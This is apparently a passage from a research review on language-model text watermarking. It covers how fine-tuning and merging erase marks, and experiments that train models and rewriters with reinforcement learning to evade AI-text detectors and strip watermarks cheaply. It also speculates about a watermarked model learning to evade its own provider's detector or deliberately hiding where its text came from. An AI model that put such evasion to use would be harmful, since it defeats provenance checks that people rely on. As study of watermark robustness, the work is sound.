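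Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, tested this by fine-tuning a marked Llama 3 8B on three kinds of text. The mark collapsed after training on ordinary text but survived training on marked text. Training on text generated with the watermark's favored and disfavored tokens swapped also weakened the mark greatly. They conclude that red tokens in the training text, the ones the watermark disfavors, cause most of the erasure.

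This also helps explain why the loss depends on the subject. Training corrects the model's preferences in contexts that occur in the data, and mathematical training data contains few of the contexts found in news reports. Scharff and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on mathematics also made the model's mathematical answers more predictable, which left less room for any mark.

A mark lasts longer if the model has seen more marked text. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small older model, by distilling a green list into it with either 40 million or about 9 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each version for 2,500 steps. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detection rate after fine-tuning on web text was 47 per cent for the version distilled with fewer tokens and 63 per cent for the other. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the rates were 48 and 81 per cent.

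Another version learned from marked text from the start of its training. It did slightly worse after web text, at 57 per cent, but reached 91 per cent after mathematics. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that a model which has never seen unmarked text treats the new subject as an exception and keeps the mark elsewhere. Training a large modern model this way would be expensive, and nobody knows whether it would bring the same benefit.

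### Marks that fade more slowly

OpenStamp, which appeared in August 2026, changes the model's final layer, the table of weights that turns the model's internal summary of the context into logits. The change divides contexts into groups by meaning and gives each group its own green list. The detector compares how likely the text is under the marked model and under the original, but it doesn't give an exact p-value. Anyone with both versions of the weights could subtract one from the other and recover the change, so the developer has to keep the original weights secret, and the method can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

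At similar fluency on Llama 2 7B, the OpenStamp detector caught over 99 per cent of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Unremovable reached about 87 per cent, while GaussMark and the distilled green list each reached between 45 and 55 per cent. Bakshi and colleagues then took models carrying each mark and fine-tuned them on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers for turning a raw language model into an assistant.

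| Mark, after instruction tuning | Detected in news text | Detected in answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list | 95% | 9% |
| GaussMark | 78% | 30% |
| Unremovable | 97% | 71% |
| OpenStamp | 100% | 70% |

The second column is more relevant, because someone who tunes a model to follow instructions will mostly use it for that. OpenStamp only matches Unremovable there, though its mark looks almost impossible to erase in the first column. On another model, Mistral 7B, OpenStamp did worse than Unremovable, with 45 per cent against 59. The results for answers also varied a good deal between runs.

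OpenMarkX, a software platform for testing such marks, first appeared in 2025 under the name PRO. Its November 2026 version includes a mark called OpenMark. Xue and colleagues noticed that a model learns a fixed watermarking rule imperfectly, while the detector still tests for the original rule, so they let the rule change during training. A small neural network sets the preferred tokens based on the ten preceding words, and the language model learns to follow it. Training adjusts both until they match. It also estimates which changes to the weights would erase the mark and makes the model less sensitive to them.

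They fine-tuned marked copies of Llama 3 8B on mathematics and tested 200-token texts at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. They used three distilled marks for comparison, and the table shows the best of the three at each point.

| Fine-tuning steps on mathematics | OpenMark | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 84% |
| 300 | 43% | 22% |
| 600 | 26% | 19% |
| 900 | 22% | 13% |
| 1,500 | 17% | 8% |

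OpenMark's detection rate was about twice that of its rivals at the start and end of the fine-tuning, but it fell by more than half within 300 steps. On programming data, OpenMark was barely ahead after 300 steps, at 43 per cent against 41. The comparison left out GaussMark and Unremovable, and the OpenStamp experiments left out OpenMark, so there is no direct comparison of the two newest designs.

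A mark may still be present even if the detector catches only 17 per cent of texts. If the detector's scores follow a normal curve, that rate means the mark shifts the score of a 200-token text by about 1.4 standard deviations on average. With equally weak evidence per token, the shift in a 2,000-token text would be 4.3 standard deviations, and I estimate that the detector would catch about 98 per cent of such texts. The developer would have to recalibrate the detector for the longer texts.

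A mark may survive merging more easily than fine-tuning. Scharff and colleagues mixed the marked weights with the unmarked original in random proportions at every training step, and trained the mixture to carry the mark. With one common merging method, this raised detection after merging by an average of 25 percentage points compared with ordinary distillation. Merging can also partly restore a mark that fine-tuning has weakened. When the researchers merged two fine-tuned copies of their marked model, one for German and one for mathematics, the mark was easier to detect in the result than in either copy.

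Some owners only need to prove that a model descends from theirs. *SAME* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a secret second code for every token in its vocabulary and trains it to answer questions written in that code. The owner then sends coded questions to a suspect model and checks whether it can answer them. Because the code relies on the model's general language ability, fine-tuning that preserves this ability should preserve the code too. After fine-tuning on film reviews, a model still gave the prearranged response every time and judged coded reviews correctly 68 per cent of the time. But the test requires access to the model's inputs and can't show whether the model wrote a particular text.

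### Deliberate removal and the "unremovable" proof

Someone who wants to remove the mark can use the same training and choose the data for that purpose. Bakshi and colleagues simulated this with LoRA on up to 60 million tokens of web text. All the marks weakened, but OpenStamp's weakened most slowly. They also tried wiping the final layer and training a new one. This removes OpenStamp's mark, but it takes more compute than fine-tuning and destroys much of the model's ability to choose words. After 800 million tokens of retraining, perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the marked model.

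Further training has also erased a mark from an image generator. In 2023, researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria introduced Stable Signature, which places a mark in the decoder, the part of an image model that produces the finished picture. The following year, another team fine-tuned the decoder until its images no longer carried the mark, with little loss of quality.

Christ and colleagues' proof that a mark is unremovable applies to someone who doesn't know the direction of the change that added it. The bonuses for all n tokens form a vector in n dimensions. If each bonus has a typical size of ε, the vector's length is about ε√n. Someone who doesn't know its direction can only move the weights at random, and a random vector has only about 1/√n of its length in any particular direction. Cancelling the mark therefore takes a move of length about εn, which is √n times as large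 as the change that added it. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, √n is about 220. The exact bound is somewhat smaller, but a random change of that order would wreck the model.

The proof by Christ and colleagues relies on the assumption that the remover's best guess about the original model is the marked model itself, with equal uncertainty in every direction around it. Clean text breaks this assumption because it contains information about how often good writers use each token, and so about which tokens the marked model overuses. Fine-tuning on clean text therefore moves the weights towards those of the original model rather than in a random direction.

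The proof also measures quality by distance from the original weights, so a model whose weights have changed a lot counts as bad even if it writes better than before. It covers only changes to the token bonuses, though Christ and colleagues argue informally that someone who removed the mark through other changes could use the resulting model to find the right bonuses.

When Christ and colleagues attacked their own mark by adding random changes to the model, detection fell to 50 per cent only once text quality had dropped to 0 out of 100. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, 500 steps of further training on web text cut detection from 98 to 24 per cent, while perplexity improved slightly. An even simpler attack is to switch the mark off. Most open models have no place in their final layer for the bonuses that carry the mark, so the developer has to add one, and anyone who inspects the model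 can see it and disable it.

This is consistent with the theorem. Christ and colleagues acknowledge that no mark can withstand someone who knows enough about good text to train an unmarked model. But removing a mark takes much less knowledge than that, and ordinary web text supplies it.

### Does reinforcement learning erase less?

So far, all the erasing has come from supervised training on other people's text. In *SLIM*, Wu and Cao (2026) compared this with reinforcement learning, using a different sort of mark that lets an author check whether a developer trained on the author's work. The author takes one passage, paraphrases its opening many times and gives each version a different continuation. A model trained on these learns that many different continuations can follow the same opening. The author later asks the model to continue the opening 60 times and tests whether the first few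 words vary more than they do when the model continues from a slightly earlier point in the passage.

The table gives the test score for three marked passages. More negative scores mean a stronger mark, and anything below −40 counts as detection.

| Further training | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −141 | −153 | −90 |
| Full fine-tuning | −128 | −65 | −51 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −52 | −48 | −46 |
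| Reinforcement learning from preferences | −135 | −158 | −103 |

Fine-tuning weakened all three marks, but reinforcement learning left them about as strong as before. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in watermarks that a student model had inherited. Those watermarks survived GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, but became almost undetectable in the student's answers after supervised fine-tuning.

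The training data could account for much of the difference. Wu and Cao hid their marks among abstracts of scientific papers. They then fine-tuned the model on 200,000 more abstracts from the same collection, which would correct it in the same contexts where the marks appeared. The reinforcement learning instead used ratings of answers to general questions. Wu and Cao don't explain the result, and three passages are too few to establish the cause. LoRA also did more damage here than full fine-tuning, which is odd because Gloaguen and colleagues found the reverse.

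There is a reason to expect a real difference, though. In supervised training the examples come from outside, and their word frequencies pull against the mark. In reinforcement learning the model writes the examples, and they carry the mark already. Take the marked model that gives "grey" 88 per cent. Each time it writes "grey" in an answer with an advantage of +1, the update pushes the word's logit up in proportion to 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. Each time it writes "overcast" in an equally good answer, the update pushes the logit of "grey" down in proportion to 0.88. On average the two cancel:

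0.88 × 0.12 − 0.12 × 0.88 = 0

Training doesn't steadily strengthen or weaken the mark as long as the reward doesn't depend on which word the model chose. The usual penalty for moving far from a reference copy of the model also helps preserve the mark, because the reference copy carries it. A long training run could still weaken the mark through random drift, or by making the model's word choices so predictable that the key no longer noticeably affects them.

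This is a prediction from the update rule, and the main durability tests don't check it. Gloaguen and colleagues left out reinforcement learning because few users of open models did it at the time, and the later tests of OpenStamp and OpenMark also used supervised fine-tuning. A fair experiment would train copies of one marked model on the same questions, some with reinforcement learning and some with supervised fine-tuning, until their weights had moved equally far. The prediction also fails if the reward depends on word choice. If answers with fewer green tokens earned more reward, the two pushes would no longer cancel, and each round of training would remove more of the mark.

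## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for escaping detection?

In several experiments since 2024, researchers have rewarded language models for producing text that detectors miss, and most of the models learned to do it. Some learned to evade style detectors, and others learned to remove the watermark from another model's text by rewriting it. None of these experiments trained a watermarked model to evade the watermark that its own sampler adds, so they are only indirect evidence about whether training could teach a model to do that.

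### From a detector's score to a reward

Most detectors return a number, such as the estimated probability that an AI wrote the text. A developer can use that number as a reward without knowing how the detector works. With group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several versions of a text, and training favours those that the detector scores lowest. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers and trains the model to favour the one with the lower score.

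A model can learn from this reward even if the detector catches everything it writes. Suppose a detector gives four versions of a text probabilities of 99, 98, 97 and 96 per cent. It flags all four, but GRPO compares them only with each other, so the last version gets an advantage of +1.34 and the first gets −1.34.

The detector's score doesn't depend on whether the text keeps its intended meaning. To measure how much this matters, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained models to paraphrase AI-written text so that a style detector called MAGE would miss it. They scored similarity of meaning from 0 to 1 and set 0.85 as the lowest acceptable average.

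Ordinary paraphrasing met that standard, but only 3 per cent of the texts escaped. When the researchers rewarded escape alone, 89.5 per cent escaped, but similarity fell below the minimum. Rewarding similarity alone preserved the meaning almost perfectly, but few texts escaped. The researchers then rewarded escape while giving meaning more weight whenever average similarity fell too low, and 72.5 per cent of the texts escaped, with a similarity of 0.857. So about a fifth of the escape-only model's success seems to have come from changing the meaning.

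### Writing that style detectors miss

*Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind, which used DPO to train Llama 2 7B to write text that various detectors would classify as human-written. The researchers measured each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

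Less than a day of training lowered the AUROC of an OpenAI detector from 0.84 to 0.63, and the model remained almost as good at predicting ordinary web text. When the researchers let the model drift further from its starting point, the AUROC fell to 0.30, so the detector usually rated the model's text as more human than human writing.

Training a model to evade one detector sometimes helped it evade others. The model trained against OpenAI's detector also lowered the AUROC of a commercial detector, Originality.ai, from 0.99 to 0.69. But its text became slightly easier for GPTZero, another commercial detector, to recognise. A model trained against a third commercial detector, Winston AI, cut that detector's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.20 but did no better than the untrained model against the typical detector. It had probably learned to exploit a weakness of Winston AI rather than to write in a more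 human style.

Nicks and colleagues also found that a model can learn to escape detection by writing nonsense when the penalty for drifting from the original model is too weak. One such model, trained against GPTZero, reached an AUROC of 0.06, but its continuation of a neuroscience abstract turned to "two 'lost' British Army battalions at Singapore".

*Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) later confirmed that a little training can make a model's text much harder to detect. A short round of DPO on about 7,000 samples lowered the average accuracy of a group of detectors by 5 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of text.

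*AuthorMist* (David and Gervais, 2025) trained a separate rewriter instead of the model that writes the original text. It used GRPO to train six versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, each against a different detector, and tested them on 300 news summaries that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 had paraphrased. Depending on the detector, 78.6 to 96.2 per cent of the rewritten texts escaped detection, with a semantic similarity above 0.94. The training penalised drift but had no separate reward for preserving meaning.

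AuthorMist did much worse when Wang and colleagues tested it against MAGE, a detector it hadn't trained against. Only 5.9 per cent of its texts escaped detection, about twice the rate for ordinary paraphrasing, and similarity was 0.81. Wang and colleagues measured similarity token by token, which is more sensitive to changed details than David and Gervais's comparison of the overall meaning of whole passages.

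In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) got much better results against unfamiliar detectors. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen rewriter on 10,000 AI-written texts, using one detector that is a classifier trained on examples and another that measures how predictable the wording is to a language model. They then tested the rewriter on about 14,700 texts, with each detector set to a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

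| Detector | Used in training? | Rewritten texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier | Yes | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | No | 0.2% |
| MAGE | No | 8.9% |

The rewriter had only one attempt at each text. Training against two different kinds of detector may have helped its skill carry over, since a trick that works on only one of them earns less reward. But the detectors were not especially strong to begin with, averaging an AUROC of 0.79 on the original texts. After rewriting, the average was 0.43. The rewriter also lost some of the texts' meaning, because the training put far more weight on escaping detection. Ranganath and Ramesh describe the remaining overlap in meaning as "nontrivial".

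In *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026) trained the model that writes the text itself. They used GRPO to train SHADE, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, against a single detector, with no reward for meaning. After training, 65 of 66 texts (98.5 per cent) escaped that detector, compared with one before. But the system could try up to ten times per prompt and used the same detector to choose among its attempts. With a single attempt, 59.1 per cent escaped.

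SHADE's high evasion rate came largely from simpler writing. The average text shrank from 551 words to 374, and the share of two-word sequences that were repeats rose from 14 to 22 per cent. The share of distinct words fell from 48 to 41 per cent, although shorter texts normally have a larger share. With no penalty for drift, the model ended up repeating the same tokens. SHADE's two entries in a competition with unfamiliar detectors finished sixth and seventh, in the middle of the ranking, so its simpler style didn't evade other detectors nearly as well.

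StealthRL and SHADE gave conflicting results on how much of a model has to change. In StealthRL, Ranganath and Ramesh trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and these were enough. In SHADE, adapters reached 80.3 per cent without a drift penalty but only 9.1 per cent with one, compared with 98.5 for full training under the same penalty. The tasks may explain the difference, because a rewriter only has to vary the wording of a finished text, whereas SHADE had to change how the model writes from the first word. Wang and colleagues' rewriters also learned with adapters, which fits this explanation, but no experiment has compared the two tasks directly.

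### Why rewriting works without the key

Removing a watermark doesn't require knowing which tokens it favours, although the secret key and the lack of a visible rule make it seem harder to escape than a style detector. Words chosen without the key are favoured, or "green", only as often as chance predicts, so each replacement dilutes the evidence.

In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests, watermarked texts of 200 tokens contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector flagged those with at least 129. A rewriter that erased the evidence at slightly more than half of the positions would bring the average text below that threshold. For a text of 1,500 tokens with an equally strong watermark, it would have to erase the evidence at about 83 per cent of positions, because longer texts contain more evidence.

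The watermark window makes evasion easier because each replacement also spoils the evidence in the next few tokens. To escape detection in a 1,500-token text by replacing tokens at random positions, a rewriter would have to replace about 83 per cent of them if the green list never changes, 58 per cent with a one-token window, and 30 per cent with a four-token window. These estimates come from the detection formula, not from an experiment.

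Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, showed that someone who knows how a watermarking scheme works can train a model to remove its marks without the provider's key or any text marked with it. They marked text with random keys of their own, had a small model paraphrase it, and used DPO to train the model to favour paraphrases that lost the mark and kept their quality. Because the keys kept changing, the model couldn't learn patterns specific to any one key.

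One study tested four watermarking schemes and counted a mark as removed if the p-value was above 0.01. A 7-billion-parameter rewriter removed at least 96.6 per cent of marks when trained on the scheme it was tested on, and at least 94.3 per cent when trained on a different one. On Gumbel-max text from a 70-billion-parameter model, the same rewriter removed 61.8 per cent before training and between 90.9 and 97.6 per cent after training on other schemes. Training cost less than $10 in computing time.

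In one example, the watermarked text had 163 green-list tokens and 36 red-list tokens. The untrained model's paraphrase had 125 green and 69 red. The trained model's had 81 green and 78 red, about the split expected by chance if half the vocabulary is green.

Diaa and colleagues think the rewriter learned to avoid copying sequences of tokens, to find replacements that do little harm to quality, and to estimate how much of the text it needs to change. These skills would work on any mark made of token choices, which could explain why training on one scheme helped against the others. But the researchers measured quality mainly with another language model, and they acknowledge that such judgments are noisy.

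### How much does reinforcement learning add?

In *RLCracker*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen rewriter on 100 watermarked texts of about 500 tokens each. They had no access to the detector, so they used a substitute for its verdict. They rewarded the rewriter for preserving meaning and for choosing words less like those in the watermarked text and more like those a model would choose without seeing that text.

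Huang and colleagues counted a rewrite as successful only if the watermark was gone and the rewrite scored above 0.7 for similarity in meaning to the original. One of the ten watermarks they tested was Unigram, which uses a single fixed green list. On 1,500-token texts with the Unigram watermark, the trained rewriter succeeded 98.5 per cent of the time, compared with 6.75 per cent for GPT-4o, a much larger model. *RLCracker* has the same headline figures in its final version, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

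GPT-4o removed the mark from 92.8 per cent of texts, but its rewrites had an average similarity of only 0.58, so nearly all of them failed the test for meaning. The comparison therefore shows how well the small model learned to keep the meaning while removing the mark.

The trained rewriter did less well against the other nine schemes, where it succeeded on about 58 to 83 per cent of long texts. The table gives success rates for five of the ten schemes.

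| Watermark | 3B rewriter, untrained | 3B rewriter, trained | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram (one fixed green list) | 5.5% | 98.5% | 6.8% |
| EWD (green list, 1-token window) | 27.3% | 73.0% | 10.2% |
| KGW (green list, 4-token window) | 44.8% | 58.0% | 49.2% |
| SIR (green list based on meaning) | 54.2% | 62.0% | 81.8% |
| SynthID-Text | 81.2% | 83.3% | 88.2% |

For the first three rows, the untrained rewriter did better the longer the window was, as the estimates above suggest. Training made little difference for SynthID-Text, the scheme used in Gemini and the basis for Claude's. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model already succeeded on 81 per cent of texts, and GPT-4o did better than the trained rewriter. The result therefore reflects the weakness of SynthID-Text against ordinary rewriting more than the power of reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues scored this watermark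 with a simple average, and a more sensitive detector might have caught more of the rewritten texts.

The Unigram result may be an exception to the rule that rewriters don't learn the key. Unigram's green list never changes, so the same words appear unusually often in every marked text, and 100 samples might be enough to learn many of them. A rewriter that ignored the key would have to replace about 83 per cent of a long text, by the estimate above, but one that knew the list could bring the green count below the threshold by swapping green words for red ones at about a quarter of the positions. The trained rewriter removed every mark while keeping an average similarity of 0.92 to the original text, which would be surprising if it had replaced most of the words.

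Huang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. For three other schemes, but not for Unigram, they trained rewriters on text marked with four keys instead of one. Success fell by at most about five percentage points, so those rewriters can't have depended much on one key's preferences. The Unigram rewriter also did worse on 500-token texts than on 1,500-token ones, although shorter texts should be easier.

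A later test found that evasion did more damage to the text. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes watermarks that a model adds because its instructions tell it to, for example by favouring certain words. After training on 100 samples, RLCracker evaded detection on more than 97 per cent of texts, while ordinary paraphrasing managed between 37 and 55 per cent. But RLCracker's rewrites were less faithful to the original meaning, with a similarity score of about 0.78, compared with about 0.96 for ordinary paraphrasing. A score of 0.78 would still count as a success under Huang and colleagues' rule, which suggests that the rule is fairly lenient.

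Ordinary rewriting also compares well with other removal methods when text quality counts. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five general removal methods on six watermarks, but did not include RLCracker. The method that removed the most marks damaged many texts. When the text also had to pass an automatic quality check, asking a language model to rewrite it gave the best average result for every watermark on the main set of prompts. Rewriting removed the basic green-list mark and passed the check for between 57 and 78 per cent of texts, depending on the model that wrote them. In a separate comparison on green lists, methods that first tried to work out the key's preferences often did worse than the best general method.

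### Must every watermark fail?

In Watermarks in the Sand (2024), Zhang and colleagues argued that, under certain conditions, no watermark can resist every attempt at removal. As Diaa and colleagues summarize the argument, an attacker must be able to make small random changes to a text and judge whether it is still good. The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the text is no worse, and repeats. After enough steps, the text has changed so much that it is close to a random choice from all the good answers to the prompt. A detector with a low false positive rate can flag only a few of those answers, so it will probably miss the text. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the watermarking scheme.

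One objection is that the argument assumes small changes can lead from the marked text to most of the other good answers. That is plausible for an essay, but less so for a proof or a computer program, where changing one step can break the whole thing and few intermediate versions work. However, proofs and programs usually carry a weaker watermark.

Another reply is that a watermark can be useful without resisting everyone. A provider might be satisfied if removal took more effort or skill than most people could manage. Diaa and colleagues tested the four schemes against this weaker standard, and all four failed it too. Their rewriters needed one pass instead of a long random walk, and had up to 46 times fewer parameters than the model whose text they rewrote. This also weakens the earlier argument that someone with a model good enough to remove the mark could have used that model to write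 the text, because the small rewriters probably couldn't have written the original answers equally well.

Huang and colleagues prove, however, that if a rewriter's word choices stay close enough to those of the watermarked model, the detector's average score will remain above its threshold. The allowed change grows with the square of the gap between the watermark's usual score and the threshold, so a strong watermark allows much more change than a weak one. But a developer can train a rewriter to exceed that limit, where the guarantee no longer applies.

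### Would a watermarked model learn the same thing?

All the rewriters in the watermark experiments used ordinary samplers, which add no watermark. The same skill wouldn't let Claude or Gemini remove their own watermarks, because their providers' samplers would mark the rewritten answer too.

In the experiments with style detectors, models that write their own text learned to evade detection without a second program. But training can change a model's style directly, while the watermark key is applied only later, in the sampler.

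If a developer left the watermark on during training and rewarded the model for low scores on the developer's keyed detector, the model could learn either of the two evasions described earlier. It could give the detector less evidence by writing shorter, more predictable or more repetitive answers, or it could learn which tokens the key favors and make them less likely.

The model would probably learn to be predictable first, because every token choice in every answer trains it to do that. What it learns about the key applies only when the same window comes up again. The reward for avoiding any one green token is also hard to detect, because in a 400-token answer that token changes the green count by one, while chance alone makes the count vary by about ten from answer to answer. With a fixed green list or a one-token window, what the model learned would apply often enough that it might also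 learn which tokens the key makes green. This is a prediction from how the training works, and none of the experiments above tested it.

Training a model to sound less like an AI could weaken its watermark even if nobody rewarded it for doing so. SHADE offers some indirect support for this. Its best-scoring model, which was trained against a style detector and had no watermark, became much more predictable during training, with a sharp fall in entropy, and its answers became about a third shorter. If it had carried a sampling watermark, the shorter length alone would have cut the strength of the evidence for the watermark by about 18 per cent, measured in standard deviations, and the lower entropy would have reduced it further.

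The same training would more directly threaten marks that depend on the model's own behaviour. A model instructed to mark its text could learn to ignore the instruction, and a mark stored in the weights would fade. *RLSpoofer* (2026) used reinforcement learning for the opposite purpose, training models to imitate another model's mark.

A provider could change the key after training to find out which lesson a watermarked model had learned. If the model had learned to counteract the old key, its text would carry the new mark at close to full strength. If its text had instead become more predictable, the new mark would be as weak as the old one.

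## Could such pressure arise without anyone intending it?

Commercial developers filter their training data, reward pleasant prose and train new models on text from old ones. Any of these practices could in principle weaken a watermark as a side effect. Developers have no obvious reason to reward a model for evading its own watermark, the way researchers in the evasion experiments rewarded models for evading other detectors.

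This could happen in three ways, which people often confuse. The first is selection, in which a filter discards marked text and later models learn from what is left. The filter's decisions need only correlate with the mark. The second is optimisation, in which a reward happens to be higher when the mark is weaker, so training pushes the model to weaken it even if nobody has noticed the correlation. The third is intention, in which the model itself aims to hide where its text came from. It would have to know about the mark, have a reason to hide it and have a way to do so.

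### Filtering AI text out of training data

Developers who collect text from the web now have a lot of AI writing to filter. Researchers ran a style detector on almost half a million English-language webpages for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). In the July 2026 sample, 10 per cent of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did over a third of those published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The detector also flagged about 1 per cent of .com pages from January 2021, when language models wrote very little of the web. That gives a rough idea of how much human writing such a filter would throw away.

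The detection company Pangram advertises its service for cleaning training data and for checking the human feedback that goes into reinforcement learning. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, took a gentler approach, using a detector's score to set how often each text appeared in the training data. With two small models, this prevented model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can follow when models train repeatedly on machine-written text.

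These are all style detectors, so they affect watermarks only indirectly. Suppose AI wrote 10 per cent of a corpus and all of that text carries one provider's watermark. A filter that removes 90 per cent of the AI pages and 1 per cent of the human ones cuts the watermarked share to about 1.1 per cent. A model trained on the filtered corpus would inherit a much fainter watermark. It wouldn't learn to avoid the watermark, because the remaining AI text still overuses the words the key favours.

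Even filtering with the provider's own keyed detector is a poor way to teach a model to avoid the key. Suppose a 400-token answer has a green-list watermark with a δ of 2 and half the vocabulary green. If 100 tokens are even choices between a green and a red word, and the context forces the other 300, the sampler picks green in about 88 of the 100 free choices. If the provider then generates two answers to every prompt and trains the model on the one with fewer green tokens, the kept answers still have green words in about 87 of those choices. Keeping the least green of 16 answers lowers the figure only to about 86, because most of the difference in green counts between answers comes from the forced tokens, which are green or red by chance.

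The model itself gives the green word a 50 per cent chance at each free choice. The kept answers use green words more often than that, so supervised training on them would move the model towards the green list. Reinforcement learning on the same detector scores would move it away, by making the words of the greener answers less likely. These predictions, which come from the formulas rather than an experiment, show that selecting weakly marked text and rewarding it can have opposite effects.

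Selecting answers for some other quality may leave the watermark intact. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that watermarking often made models too cautious or too permissive. Generating two to four watermarked answers and keeping the best one corrected this, and detection worked as well as before.

### Training repeatedly on chosen outputs

A mild preference can become a strong one if developers apply it repeatedly. Suppose readers keep one kind of answer twice as often as another, and each new model learns from the answers they kept. An even mix becomes 67 to 33 after one round, 80 to 20 after two and 89 to 11 after three. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves more generally that if people choose outputs according to some reward, repeated retraining on their choices maximises the expected reward,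 even though no developer trained on it directly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) adds that the outputs people see can also change their tastes, and therefore their later choices.

This process would weaken a watermark only if readers preferred answers in which it is weaker, and there is little sign that they do. Google compared ratings of marked and unmarked text across 20 million responses and found no meaningful difference. Anthropic notes that raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. But because both tests compared marked text with unmarked text, they wouldn't show whether readers prefer something that weakens the mark, such as short answers.

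Repeated self-training can even strengthen a model's bias towards the words its sampler favours. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found a case that researchers could easily cause by accident. Many researchers generate text with a program called vLLM and fix its random seed so that others can reproduce their results. If they set one seed for a whole batch, vLLM uses the same random numbers at the same position in every answer. Its sampling rule is equivalent to Gumbel-max with ordinary random numbers instead of keyed ones, so the same words get an advantage throughout the batch. Training on the batch makes those words more probable, and if the next round uses the same seed, they are chosen by a larger margin.

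In one 1.6-billion-parameter model, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 98 to 15 per cent in three rounds of training without a separate seed for each answer. With separate seeds, the share stayed above 99 per cent. Going back to separate seeds after the three rounds restored most of the variety, but one phrase still opened 46 per cent of the samples, so training had changed the model's weights to favour that phrase.

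Liu and Han compare the shared seed to a watermark without a key. A real watermark also reuses its random numbers in every answer and every round, but only where the same window of words recurs. The effect should therefore be much weaker with a real watermark, though they didn't test this. If it occurred, the model would lean towards its key, which is the opposite of evasion. The lost variety would become a problem when the provider changed the key, because there would be fewer open choices for the new key to influence.

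Self-training doesn't always reduce variety. Over nine rounds, Drayson and colleagues saw a diversity score fall by about 70 per cent in both models when they sampled at a temperature of 0.9. When GPT-2 sampled at the normal temperature of 1, its score rose from 95 to almost 100, while its text became much less like human writing. A small change in the sampling settings can therefore determine whether later models' text has more or less room for a watermark.

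### Rewards for human-sounding prose

People who rate answers haven't consistently punished recognisable AI style. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that raters helped create it by preferring clearly structured answers, which may have encouraged models to use more em dashes. Readers now often complain about "AI slop", but they don't agree on what it is. *SlopBench* (2026) cites a study in which pairs of readers' agreement on slop labels ranged from −0.15 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reward based on such complaints would be noisy, and different developers would probably push their models in different directions.

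Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, built a more systematic reward at Meta. They first had language models compare sections of scientific papers by human experts with model-written versions. The language models rated the model-written versions higher in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases, so training on these ratings would encourage AI style. The researchers then had a model revise the grading instructions until the human originals scored higher. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on the new grades, looked for remaining differences between its writing and the human originals, and trained it again. In small blind tests that the researchers judged themselves, the trained model's paper sections beat the original model's by 16 to 2. A similar method won by 19 to 1 on stories.

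This kind of training is relevant because its reward comes from the difference between human and model writing, and any watermark in the model's text is part of that difference. But the grading instructions were short and in plain language, so they couldn't have listed a watermark key's preferences for thousands of windows of text. The learned criteria were things like leaving out unnecessary detail. The researchers reported no tests on watermarked text.

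A style reward can change a model's vocabulary without weakening a keyed watermark. Anthropic gives "quietly" as an example of a word that AI models overuse. Suppose training teaches a model to avoid it, so that a choice between "quietly" and "softly" becomes a choice between "softly" and "gently". The key influences the new choice just as it did the old one, so the watermark is as strong as before if the new words are as close in probability as the old ones were.

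A green list that never changes is a partial exception. With such a list, "quietly" is always green or always red, and if it is green, penalizing its use also weakens the watermark slightly. But in a long list of disliked words, about half would be green and half red, so the effects would mostly cancel.

The more likely side effect is a loss of entropy, which Tommasel and Rodriguez saw when their model learned to evade a style detector. A reward for natural prose might also lower entropy by training the model to favor the safest wording.

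But a reward for human-sounding prose could also raise entropy. Several style detectors flag text that another language model can predict too easily, so a model trained to escape them might learn to vary its wording, which would make the watermark easier to embed. It might instead learn to assign very high probability to a few unusual words, which would make embedding harder. A developer would have to measure the watermark's strength before and after training to know which had happened.

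The reward could also come to depend on part of the key through the detector. The recent AI text used to train a style detector will include watermarked examples. If there are enough of them and the watermark has a short window, the detector might learn to treat some of the word pairs that the key makes more common as signs of AI writing. Detectors that measure predictability could develop a similar bias if their reference model had trained on watermarked text, because that model would give green words slightly higher probability. A developer who rewarded a model for evading either kind of detector, intending only to improve its style, would then also be penalising green words. This follows from the way watermarks pass to student models, but none of the experiments described here tested it, and the effect would probably be tiny with a four-token window.

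### How a score can teach a hidden habit

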